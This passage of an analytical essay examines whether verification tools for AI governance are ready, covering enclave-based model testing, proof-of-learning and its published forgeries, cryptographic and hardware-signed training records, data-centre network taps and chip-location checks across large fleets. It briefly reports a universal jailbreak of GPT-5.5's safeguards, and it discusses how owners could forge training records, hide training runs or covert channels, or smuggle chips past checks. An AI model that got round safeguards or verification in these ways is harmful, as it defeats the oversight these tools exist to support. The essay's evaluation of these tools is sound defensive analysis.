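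The third property matters most to a regulator. In April 2026 the UK's institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a general way around them, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't verify the final configuration. Despite its access and expertise, the institute couldn't confirm that its findings applied to the product people were using.

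To solve this, the developer would have to use enclaves to serve its customers as well as to run the test, and attest to what runs there, as in the Cambridge design. A hash of the weights wouldn't be enough, because safeguards can include separate filters and monitoring that a company changes without touching the model. Beers and Toner had listed protection against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one as a feature of future systems.

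An evaluator could do an easier but partial check by sending some disposable questions to both the model in the enclave and the public service, then comparing the answers. This might expose a completely different model, but probably not a small change that affects only certain requests.

These distinctions bear mainly on premise 2 of the readiness argument, that the mechanism does what the policy needs. The Gemini pilot comes close if the policy is meant to keep a benchmark from accidentally leaking into training data. If the policy is to license products based on their test results, none of the trials has yet shown the necessary link between the results and the product.

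### When the owner wants to cheat

Google and AVERI both wanted the pilot to succeed, and people from both organisations signed the technical report. Google had little to gain from stealing the questions beyond a better score on one benchmark, and a lot to lose if anyone found out. Many developers are probably in a similar position. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

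Reputation doesn't remove every problem, even between partners. NPR also describes evaluators assessing much more powerful companies without a uniform set of rules. AVERI's decision to accept code it couldn't read was sensible for a first trial, but a small auditor that relies on the developer's goodwill for access might find it hard to refuse the same request in a more important trial.

Arms control is a harder case, and AVERI doesn't claim to have solved it. Its founder, Miles Brundage, and more than 30 researchers proposed a scale of assurance on which Level 1 is roughly today's limited testing and Level 4 is "treaty-grade", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

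Suppose two states agree not to deploy models above some level of skill at cyberattacks, and each wants proof that the other is complying. The state under inspection owns the machines, so it has time to attack them physically. The assumption about collusion also fails, because a government can order its cloud companies to cooperate, and its chip maker too if it makes its own chips. If it buys chips from the other side, it has to trust a company that answers to its rival.

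A cheating state could also submit a different model and keep a more capable one elsewhere. The enclave can prove a great deal about the model inside it but nothing about any other. For a treaty, inspectors would need the third property and a way to find undeclared machines.

Schnabl and colleagues partly address distrust of any one chip maker by suggesting that the parties repeat the audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that each can rely on whichever it trusts. This makes a result harder to fake, because a cheat would have to defeat every enclave. But it also makes the weights and questions less safe, because a leak from any one enclave would expose them. Two companies might accept this tradeoff, but two military rivals would probably hesitate.

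The procedure transfers better than the security does. OpenMined ran it on an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud in 2024 and on an Intel processor in Google's cloud in 2026, so the software for joint approval isn't tied to one vendor's enclave. Inspectors and hosts could use mock data, shared code review and a veto for each side on a machine that both had helped to build and guard. They would need much longer than 28 minutes, since each side would have good reason to suspect every line of the other's code.

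## Proving how a model was trained

The Gemini evaluation gave outsiders evidence about how a finished model behaves, but not about how Google trained it. Many proposed rules apply to training. A treaty might cap the computation used to train a model, and a regulator might forbid some kinds of training data. To check compliance with either rule, a verifier has to establish what happened on thousands of chips over several months, usually without seeing the data or the weights.

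Training starts from a model whose weights are random numbers. At each step the training program takes a batch of data, works out which small changes to the weights would make the model do better on it, and makes them. Write θᵢ for the weights after *i* steps, sᵢ for the running averages that the program carries from step to step (the optimizer state), and dᵢ for the next batch. A step is then

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = *f*(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

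where *f* is the training procedure. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which deals with companies that fine-tune a model for a client, defines the claim to check in similar terms. The client knows the dataset, the settings and a hash of the starting weights, and wants to confirm that the final weights came from running the declared steps on that data.

If a verifier can confirm how a model was trained, it can estimate the amount of computation used. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Ruling out a second, undeclared run requires a different kind of evidence.

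Repeating the whole training run to check how a model was trained would double the cost and often wouldn't settle anything. According to *SciCheck* (2026), two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points end with different and equally valid weights. However, anyone who has the same starting weights and batches can redo a few training steps and get the same result, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

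### Replaying a few steps

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built a verification method on such short stretches in *Proof-of-Learning*. They were thinking partly of disputes over stolen models, in which the rightful owner could produce a training record and the thief could not. Their procedure goes roughly like this:

1. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, every so many steps. It also records which data it used in between, with hashes of that data, and the training settings.
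2. The verifier picks some of the intervals, favouring those in which the weights changed most.
3. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint, redoes the steps with the recorded data, and measures how far its result is from the next checkpoint.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, the interval passes. The threshold can't be zero because honest machines round differently.

The tests used image classifiers, the larger of which was ResNet-50, with about 23 million parameters. The trainer mainly needed extra storage. Honest records passed, and Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who had only the final weights and the dataset would need to do at least as much work as real training to forge a passing record.

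The proof-of-learning preprint came out in March 2021. That August, Zhang, Liu and colleagues posted *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, which appeared at a leading security conference in 2022. They had made records that passed the check with much less computation than an honest record requires, without stealing anyone's checkpoints or breaking any encryption. Replaying a step shows that the two checkpoints and the data between them are consistent, but someone can arrange that consistency without having trained the model.

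In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included most of the team behind the original method, found that the earlier forgeries either couldn't be reproduced or worked only against weak versions of the check, so a verifier could stop them by changing its settings. They then produced forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation.

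Fang and colleagues also explained why a better version of the check would be hard to prove sound. To set the threshold, the verifier needs to know how much two honest replays can differ. It also needs some guarantee that no other method produces the same weights with less computation. The researchers showed that proving assumptions like these would require solving open problems in the theory of machine learning. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of the method without understanding better how training works. Such checks may still be hard to fool, but their builders can't currently prove it.

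### Fixing the data order and the rounding

Later work limited how a trainer could forge a training record. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had the trainer commit to a random seed in advance. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so a dishonest trainer can no longer choose them to fit a forged record. They also used the fact that a language model briefly fits data it has just seen better than other data. If a trainer claims that a batch came just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on that batch.

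The tests used language models, including one the size of GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters. The checks caught a wide range of attacks, including all the known forgeries of proof-of-learning. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that the method rarely detects data the trainer adds without declaring it, because a model can show the right pattern of brief overfitting on all the declared data and still have learned from something else.

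Sampling has the same difficulty, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a verifier replays each step with probability *p*, and *k* of the steps are false. If a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 1%, a cheat who falsifies 500 steps is caught 99.3% of the time, but one who falsifies 10 is caught less than 10% of the time. This is good enough to enforce a limit on computation, because hiding a lot of computation takes many false steps. It works much less well for enforcing a ban on certain data if a small amount of that data can do the harm.

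*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for an error threshold by letting an auditor reproduce training exactly. Different chips add the same numbers in different orders, and since each addition involves rounding, the results drift apart. The trainer therefore computes at higher precision than it needs and rounds the intermediate results. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. The method reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA chip, for ResNet-50 and for a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

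Because the results must match exactly, a forger cannot hide changes within an error tolerance. But an auditor in this scheme has to repeat the training, and "optimistic" means that everyone accepts the result unless an auditor objects. A company that outsources a small training job might find an auditor willing to repeat it, but hardly anyone could repeat a frontier run.

In 2026 other researchers went back to accepting small differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes a check that replays steps on different hardware, compares the gradients (the computed changes to the weights), and sets the allowed difference by how much honest runs vary between machines in practice. *SciCheck* requires each trainer to post the dataset, model design and procedure before training. It combines replays with a neural network that assesses whether a series of snapshots looks like real training, and it limits how many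 steps may repeat the corresponding step from the previous pass through the data. These additions are sensible, but a forger will look first for weaknesses in any limit based on observed honest runs.

### Cryptographic proofs of each step

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the inputs. To use one for training, the prover publishes commitments, which fix the dataset and the weights without revealing them, and rewrites each training step as a large set of equations. The prover then produces a short proof that the committed values satisfy the equations. A forger would have to break the underlying cryptography, which is a much better-studied problem than fooling a distance threshold.

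Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind, Kaizen, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. After each training step, Kaizen gives the verifier a single proof that covers all the steps so far. They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds, however long the training had been. Generating the proof took about 15 minutes per step, so a single pass through 50,000 images would take about a month.

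Later systems are much faster. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues that proves each update in less than a second for a model with 10 million parameters, but they still consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. If the time grew in proportion to the size of the model, proving one update of Llama 3.1 405B could take up to 11 hours, and its much larger batches would add to that. A prover could share the work among many machines, but the proofs would add to the cost of an already expensive run. *OVIG* likewise describes current proof systems as costly and hard to deploy for large models.

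A proof of this kind shows only that the trainer ran the declared procedure on the committed data. If a rule bans a kind of data, someone must still prove that the committed data contains none of it. The trainer could also have trained another model without producing a proof.

### Logs that the hardware signs

In the third approach, the machine records its own work. In a simple version, the platform measures the training code before it starts, hashes the dataset, counts the operations as they run, hashes the final weights, and signs these records with a device key. A verifier who trusts the key and the code can then use the records to identify the data, the amount of computation and the resulting model.

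*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small proof of concept that uses software to prove part of how a model was trained. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings through an interface, and the platform trains the model and issues a signed record of the input and output files. Anyone can later check whether a file matches the record. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, and users have to trust whoever runs the platform.

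Moving the signing into a chip's enclave would reduce that trust, but current confidential computing is typically not suitable for large-scale training of models with several terabytes of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI. The owner's physical access to the machines is a weakness here, as it is in model evaluations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what an enclave-based design could in principle verify, including the amount of computation, the training data and that some operation did not happen.

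A signed log is useful against a treaty violator only if the violator can't run chips that don't log. To address this, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For every fingerprint they found, the owner would have to produce the record of a permitted training run that explained it. If an illegal run used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. The inspectors would still need a list of all the chips and a way to check the owner's records. Shavit proposed checking the records with a form of replay, so the problem of forged checkpoints applies here too.

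### A prototype at two billion parameters

The largest demonstration that gives both a size and an overhead is Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses*, from September 2026. They designed it for machine-learning papers rather than treaties, so that researchers could prove what data they had trained on and readers could trust a result without paying to reproduce it.

Liu and Sharma's system records every training step in a chain of signed entries, each of which depends on the one before. Each entry holds a hash of the batch and a fingerprint of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The weight fingerprint is computed by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors, which is fast enough to do at every step. They prove that any change to the weights that leaves this fingerprint intact must alter many of them, so a small, targeted edit would change the fingerprint.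 A random selection of steps is also replayed in full during training, and the more computation goes into replays, the smaller the chance that a false step goes undetected.

Because the checking happens alongside the training, the verifier needs little computing power of its own. It reads the finished record and compares the last fingerprint with the released model. If the trainer publishes both the model and the data, the verifier can determine whether the run used a given sample.

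On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. Llama 3.1 405B has 200 times as many parameters, and Meta reports that training it took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. That model is two years old, but developers of newer models seldom publish such figures. If the overhead stayed at 19%, it would add about 5.9 million chip-hours, or roughly $12 million at $2 an hour. A large developer could afford that, but it might object to training for almost a fifth longer than a rival that skipped the check.

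The overhead could rise above or fall below 19% in larger training runs, which have both wider matrices and bigger batches. Fingerprinting multiplies a weight matrix of width *d* by a number of vectors that is a fixed fraction of *d*, so the fingerprinting work per weight grows with the model's width. The training work per weight grows with the number of tokens in the batch. The trainer could also use fewer vectors, which would reduce the computation but make the fingerprint less secure.

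The replays would have to scale too. Each one needs a copy of Llama's weights and the usual optimizer state, which takes almost five terabytes at 32-bit precision. The replay must also give the same result on a machine of about 16,000 chips, where failures are common. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of the Llama run, about eight a day. Treating every restart as suspicious would make the training record useless, but excusing them all would give a dishonest developer about eight chances a day to cheat.

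Developers have also changed how they train models since GPT-2. Much of the later stages of training current models is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, sometimes with outside tools. A system can hash that data as it appears, but replaying the step that produced it takes more work than replaying a training step on text from a file.

The security assumptions would be harder to carry over than the speed. In the mathematical version of the protocol, the component that signs the entries proves cryptographically that it ran the right code. This is slow, so Liu and Sharma's version instead uses an obfuscated program, which is code scrambled to stop people from understanding it or extracting its keys. They assume that the trainer has full user-level control of the training process but can't forge, copy or modify this program. They cite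 a 2003 design by Chow and colleagues for hiding keys in code, which other cryptographers broke within a few years. Liu and Sharma's own program may be much better. They tested the system against adversarial training, but a state would probably try to forge, copy or modify the program instead.

### Accounting for a whole cluster

None of these methods reveals a training run that the owner didn't declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore splits verification into two parts. Inspectors check that declared work happened as described, and they separately check for unexplained activity at known data centres and for hidden data centres.

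The RAND report proposes six layers of evidence for proving how a model was trained. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside them: taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensors connect most directly to proof-of-learning. Inspectors would replay part of the declared work, estimate how much power the whole job should have used, and compare that with the sensor readings. The report lists detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay as an unsolved problem. It predicts that the technical layers will remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

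*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world. All traffic passes through the device, which hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the owner has to produce the matching data for checking at a secure facility.

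In this design, the two sides don't need to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters let the owner see everything that the verifier receives. A cheating owner could hide messages in spare fields of the network traffic or in the traffic's timing, so the device overwrites the spare fields with random numbers and evens out the timing. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.

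The device wouldn't stop a secret training run inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the results out. Leaking a terabyte of model weights at one megabit per second would take about three months. The design assumes that the traffic consists mostly of answers to customers and that physical monitoring ensures no cable bypasses the device. It leaves the replay of the hashed work to others. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

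Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* argues that small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts can come close to representing what a treaty needs. This is fairly convincing for the taps, because a device that handles one cable does the same job in a small data centre as in a large one. His *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* also notes that stock-trading networks already use programmable taps at very high speeds. The argument is less convincing for the replays. Replays are most exact on hardware identical to the owner's, but, as his *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* acknowledges, inspectors are then using the suspect's own technology to catch the suspect. He proposes isolating a copy of the owner's system and adding a separate replay device that the verifier controls.

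### What Amodo has and hasn't built

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design describes a pilot it is building that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The recomputation uses DiFR, an algorithm that reruns a model's answers and checks them while allowing for harmless differences between machines. DiFR checks inference rather than training, but if inspectors can account for everything a cluster did as ordinary answers to users, there is little room left for a hidden training run. One of the claims Amodo Design hopes to make provable is that a chip was used only for inference.

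Amodo also published a status report, or SitRep, on the 17 pieces of engineering that this approach needs, in response to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verifiable slowdown by the United States and China. *Fides*, an independent open-source project that imitates parts of the system in software, summarises the grades as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, not 17, so at least one of the counts is wrong, but the grades for individual items are still informative.

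Work was under way on the algorithms for recomputation and on ways to handle answers that don't reproduce exactly. Nobody had started on new types of tap with bandwidth limits, a fully reproducible software stack for inference, or reproducible network traffic. The security of the recomputation servers, the devices that block hidden channels, and the reporting of results were all behind schedule. Wiping a chip's memory to remove anything undeclared was graded uncertain. The methods for comparing two answers had therefore advanced, but most of the safeguards against an owner evading the comparison had not. Low grades from a builder are more believable than high ones, although they also help to make the case for funding.

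*Fides* shows how far software can go without hardware. Its demonstration has about a 46% chance per period of catching a device that hides training among its inference, and a more than 99.7% chance over ten periods. But the device and its activity are simulated, and according to the project's notes, the classifier is not robust to adversaries.

Forecasts of when verification technology will be ready depend on what they include. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* suggests that technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years, though its writer had recommended grants to some of the people building it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, but that verifying others would require major investment. The working draft *A system overview for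 near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using taps and recomputation, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature.

### Before and after the first forger

In 2021, Jia and colleagues considered several ways of forging a training record and estimated how much work each would take. Forgeries that defeated their scheme appeared five months after their preprint. Their demonstration that an honest trainer's steps can be replayed still holds, but their estimate of a forger's work failed because it depended on predicting which attacks other people would devise.

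Fang and colleagues found that adjusting the method's settings stopped the first forgeries, but they then published new ones that took less computation and passed the adjusted check. A regulator that had adopted the method in 2022 and made those adjustments would probably have felt safe until then. Testing a new design against every known attack, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud did, is therefore necessary, but how many attacks are known depends on how much effort has gone into finding them. A state that wanted to hide a training run could spend far more on finding attacks than these academics did, and would have no reason to publish them.

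A prototype's age is also a poor guide to its security unless people have been trying to break it. Liu and Sharma have made such attempts a little more likely by opening a public leaderboard for certified training runs, where a better rank gives people a modest reason to cheat. Catching a cheater would show that the system had passed a real test, though a confession from someone who cheated undetected would be more useful.

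Cryptographic proofs rely on mathematical problems that people have tried for years to solve efficiently, so much of the testing for a new proof system is already done. Its code still has to be checked for bugs. The main obstacle is speed, which a builder can measure without anyone attacking the system.

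## From a few machines to a whole fleet

Premise 3 of the readiness argument, that a system would work across everything a rule covers, can fail even if nobody forges or smuggles anything. The fingerprint test covered 24 chips, and the B200 measurement located one server. A defect in one chip per thousand would probably not have shown up in either test, but in a fleet of a million it would affect a thousand chips.

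### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

So 300 trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 1%. Getting the bound down to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

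The B200 measurement rejected all 11 of its decoy sites. With 11 trials, the exact upper bound on the false-acceptance rate is about 24%, so a method that wrongly accepts almost one decoy in four could, with some luck, have rejected all 11. The V100 run also rejected 11 out of 11, and pooling the two lowers the bound to 13%. Even 13% is optimistic, because the 22 comparisons rest on only two sets of timings, one per server.

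The choice of decoys matters too. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* lists the decoys for the earlier run in Sofia, where Sydney was 13,191 km outside the permitted region and New York was 3,158 km outside it. A method that can rule out cities this far away may still be unable to separate two cities 100 km apart.

The fingerprint test has a similar problem. Tee and Happel's lower bound of 98.5% for paired runs is what 240 independent trials would yield. Their 480 runs make 240 pairs, but the runs came from only 24 chips. If some chips have unusually noisy fingerprints, the number of independent trials is closer to 24, and up to about 12% of chips could be hard to recognise.

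A larger fleet also creates more chances for two chips to look alike. Twenty-four chips make 276 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. A verifier that knows which chip should be answering compares the reply only with that chip's record, so most of those pairs don't matter. Lookalikes could matter if a smuggler who owns thousands of chips searches among them for one to leave in place of the one being smuggled. Tee and Happel expect a larger fleet to need more fingerprints per chip.

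The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later use, and an adversary breaks that assumption. Suppose a location check wrongly accepts one site in a thousand. Tests at eleven random sites would miss the flaw about 99% of the time. A smuggler who finds such a site can send every chip there and pass every check, so the failure rate is 0.1% for random sites and 100% for the smuggler. More random trials would tighten the bound only on the rate for random sites.

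Honest owners don't go looking for failures, so the same arithmetic works much better for false alarms.

### A million chips and a small error rate

Suppose smugglers have diverted 5,000 chips from a fleet of 1,000,000. A daily check flags 95% of the diverted chips and 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but favorable to the check.

On the first day the check flags 4,750 diverted chips and 995 honest ones, so about 83% of the flagged chips are diverted. The check runs every day. If its errors are independent from day to day, an honest chip has a 0.999³⁰ chance, or about 97%, of getting through 30 days without an alarm, so about 29,400 honest chips are flagged at least once. By then the check has also flagged practically all the diverted chips, but they make up only about one in seven of the flagged chips.

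A better rule for the same data is to wait until a chip has failed three times.

| Rule for flagging a chip | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single check | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |
| Fails at least once in 30 days | 5,000 | 29,400 | 15% |
| Fails at least three times in 30 days | 5,000 | 4 | 99.9% |

The drawback is a delay of a few days, which is small if the smuggler plans to use the chips for years. The share of true alarms also depends on how common diversion is. With 500 diverted chips instead of 5,000, only 32% of the first day's alarms would be true, even though the check would be just as accurate.

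The last row of the table depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, and real errors often aren't. A chip behind a slow connection, or one registered at the wrong address, will fail every day. If all the false alarms were of this kind, the same 995 honest chips would fail each time, and waiting for three failures would clear none of them. Investigators would have to look into each case once and correct the record.

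There is some evidence that network delays persist in this way. In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues compared the fastest round-trip times between hundreds of landmarks in each hour of one day. The times from any two hours had a correlation of at least 99.5%. A second check an hour later would therefore mostly measure the same slow route again. Long-distance routes tend to change over several days, so checks a week apart would be more informative.

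Other errors hit many chips at once, such as when a landmark goes down or a faulty update goes out. Suppose there are no false alarms on 99 days out of 100, and 10% of honest chips fail on the remaining day. The average false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but on the bad day 99,500 honest chips fail alongside 4,750 diverted ones, so only about one alarm in 22 is true. A smuggler who knew when the next update was due could use the confusion to move chips.

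Repeated checks can also miss the same chips each time. The 5% of diverted chips that pass on the first day may belong to the smugglers who prepared best, and would then pass on the thirtieth day too. In that case, the check would never find 250 of the 5,000 diverted chips, and those would probably be held by the people the government most wants to catch.

A verifier can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. In IAPS's Osaka example, raising the limit on reply times from 13 ms to 14 ms would cause fewer false alarms for chips on bad connections, but it would also let a smuggled chip in Shanghai pass if it had a good private line.

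Avellar and Grunewald want delay checks to run continuously as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This is sensible, but the error rate determines how much work the inspectors have. The administration has asked for $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal year 2027, to cover everything the bureau does, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough. Alarms would probably cluster by data centre, though, so one visit could clear hundreds of chips.

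### What a small test leaves out

People who run a demonstration know which chips they are testing, but a regulator would need a registry of a million chips, with their owners and addresses. Existing records don't provide enough information to build one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that export filings give cumulative shipments rather than what a site holds today, and that the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The chips also pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers, and tracking re-exports would require the cooperation of foreign governments. Each wrong entry in the registry could cause a false alarm every day.

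Chips also break. At the rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a test with 24 chips would need a replacement about once in nine years. A fleet of a million would need 4,500 a year, nearly as many as the diverted chips in the example above. The rate comes from a fleet of 1,056 chips, about five of which broke per year, so it may be far from the rate at other data centres.

Some chips can't take part. NVIDIA's location software starts with Blackwell, but a real fleet would also include Hopper (the H100's generation) and Ampere, the two older generations TechInformed names. Chips in isolated data centres are a harder case. If 2% of the fleet were in such places, 20,000 chips that hadn't been diverted would never respond, four times the number of diverted ones. Commerce would have to exempt these chips or inspect them some other way, and smugglers would have a reason to claim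 the exemption.

Measuring server locations also takes time and traffic. Cho and colleagues investigated whether 559 commercial VPN servers were in the countries their operators claimed, since VPN companies have a motive to exaggerate their coverage. They report that an earlier study of this kind needed a full day of data collection for each of the larger providers. Pinging a server from every available landmark can also resemble a denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine with traffic to knock it offline.

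With 780 landmarks each sending three pings per server, one round for the 559 servers takes about 1.3 million requests. A round for a million chips would take 2.3 billion. Cho and colleagues looked for a smaller set of landmarks that would produce the same verdicts as the full set, though matching the full set doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct. Fourteen random landmarks reproduced 90% of the verdicts. Reproducing all of them took 280 carefully chosen landmarks, which still cut traffic by almost two-thirds. The 780 landmarks were also unevenly spread, with 438 in Europe and only 122 in Asia.

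A chip's location should be easier to check than a VPN server's in one respect, because a registered chip has an address. Cho and colleagues' main difficulty was that a server could be anywhere, so they didn't know which landmarks were near it. A verifier can time a chip's replies to the few landmarks near its address and investigate further if a reply is slow.

### Three servers and a location tag

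NIST, the US standards agency, built a location check for cloud servers long enough ago that we can see what happened to it. Companies wanted to keep some data within one country, but cloud software moves work between machines automatically. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* described the check in a first draft in 2012 and a final report in 2015.

*Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype whose main version was a cluster of three identical Dell servers, with a fourth running the management software. Each server had a security chip that stored hashes of its start-up software and a location tag. A central service compared these with known good values, and the system moved a customer's work only to a server that passed. The team came from NIST, Intel and two security companies, HyTrust and RSA, whose products the prototype used. The team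 criticized older methods partly because nobody could automate them or scale them up.

The server's owner wrote the location tag into the security chip during set-up, and nothing measured where the server actually was. If someone had moved the server to another country, it would have kept reporting the old location with a valid signature. The tag can help an honest cloud company avoid mistakes, but it doesn't protect against an owner who lies.

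After the first draft, Route Fifty (2013), a news site for state and local government, reported that the scheme was in limited use, had a complex workflow and needed automation before it could scale. Some hoped it would become a standard offering from cloud companies. Bartock, Scarfone and Feldman (2016) wrote in *Implementing Trusted Geolocation Services in the Cloud* that the proof of concept showed the service to be "a feasible solution".

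The 2015 report described some of the difficulties. Someone needed physical access to each server to switch on the security features, and the steps varied by manufacturer. Three servers would take an afternoon. For a million chips at eight to a server, 20 minutes per server would come to about 42,000 hours, or some 20 years of work for one person, unless the factory did it first. Bartock and colleagues also called managing the known good values a critical operations challenge. Those values change with every update to the start-up software, so an owner who installs an update before the new values are listed will fail the check, which someone can fix by hand when there are only three identical servers.

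OpenStack, a widely used open-source system for running clouds, had a similar experimental filter that sent sensitive work only to trusted machines. OpenStack's *Note TrustedFilter deprecation in docs* shows that the filter relied on the same Intel technology. It isn't clear whether NIST's own OpenStack version used this filter. In May 2017, five years after adding it, OpenStack (2017) marked the filter for removal because of a lack of tests and activity. In its removal notice that November, OpenStack said that the filter had always been experimental, that no continuous testing proved it still worked, and that it had "no reported users".

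NIST later published guides for other kinds of cloud software, but its *NCCoE Releases Three Publications on Trusted Cloud and Hardware-Enabled Security* still offers two of these as blueprints for "example proof of concept implementations". Intel, introducing a newer set of tools for the same purpose, says customers had found it hard to adopt its security technologies on a broad scale because they lacked the software to integrate and deploy them.

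None of this shows that the 2015 design was infeasible. Perhaps most customers were content with a contractual promise about where their data would be. A legal mandate would remove that reason for disuse by requiring exporters to install the mechanism. Someone would still have to keep the lists current and test the software after each release. Remote attestation has spread furthest in products such as phones and game consoles, where one company does that work for every device.

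### What gets easier with numbers

Some methods work better as a system grows, so a small test can understate how well they would work in use. The B200 researchers' method did better with 168 probes than in their earlier Sofia run, which used 30 distant landmarks. Extra landmarks can't do much harm in this kind of check if they are honest and in the right place, because each one can only shrink the region where the chip might be.

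A large fleet also gives the verifier a baseline. With only 24 chips, it can't tell whether a slow reply is unusual, but with thousands of the same model in the same region, it can learn what honest replies look like and spot the ones that don't fit. It can also learn from which chips fail together. If all 10,000 chips at a site stop replying at once, the likely cause is the network, but if only 50 stop, the verifier should check where those 50 are.

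The cost per chip also falls as the fleet grows, because a landmark network's cost depends mostly on how much of the world it covers, not on how many chips it times. At the $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the network would cost $2,500 to $12,500 per chip per year for a fleet of 1,000 chips, and $2.50 to $12.50 for a fleet of a million.

A small sample can also work in the verifier's favour. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the bureau pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. If smugglers had diverted 0.5% of a fleet, 600 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip, whether the fleet held one million chips or ten million. Because the bureau picks the chips, smugglers can't steer the checks towards easy cases. An owner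 could still send a different chip with a forged serial number, so the staff who receive the chips would need training to spot forgeries. Avellar and Grunewald class the method as novel, and it is not yet known how many honest owners would miss a 24-hour deadline.

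## Remote attestation in phones, consoles and games

The prototypes for governing AI chips have each run on a few machines, but phone makers have shipped remote attestation for about ten years. Supporters of on-chip governance can therefore also argue that if billions of phones can already prove what software they are running, getting AI chips to do the same should be an engineering problem, not an open research question.

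The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, writes in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that chip makers have already deployed much of the necessary technology, even on leading AI chips. Its examples are the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks on chips in its own data centres, and multiplayer games that use a security chip in the player's PC to prevent cheating. CNAS (December 2024) repeated these examples and added defence products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that location pings could use the secure channels that NVIDIA already runs for its attestation service.

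The argument has three premises:

- Attestation works routinely on billions of devices.
- AI chips would need roughly the same functions, and they already have many of the parts.
- The conditions that make attestation work on those devices also hold for AI chips under a governance rule.

AI chips have many of the parts, including the H100's individual key and signed reports. But CNAS says that commercial versions of the technology typically aren't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. Similarly, according to a proposal for conditional export controls published on rebuilding.tech, delay-based location could use functions already on advanced chips, but other mechanisms might need years of research to make secure.

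If the precedent does carry over, it helps most where prototypes provide the least evidence, because phones and games involve huge numbers of devices, and some of the owners try hard to cheat.

### Android's shared keys

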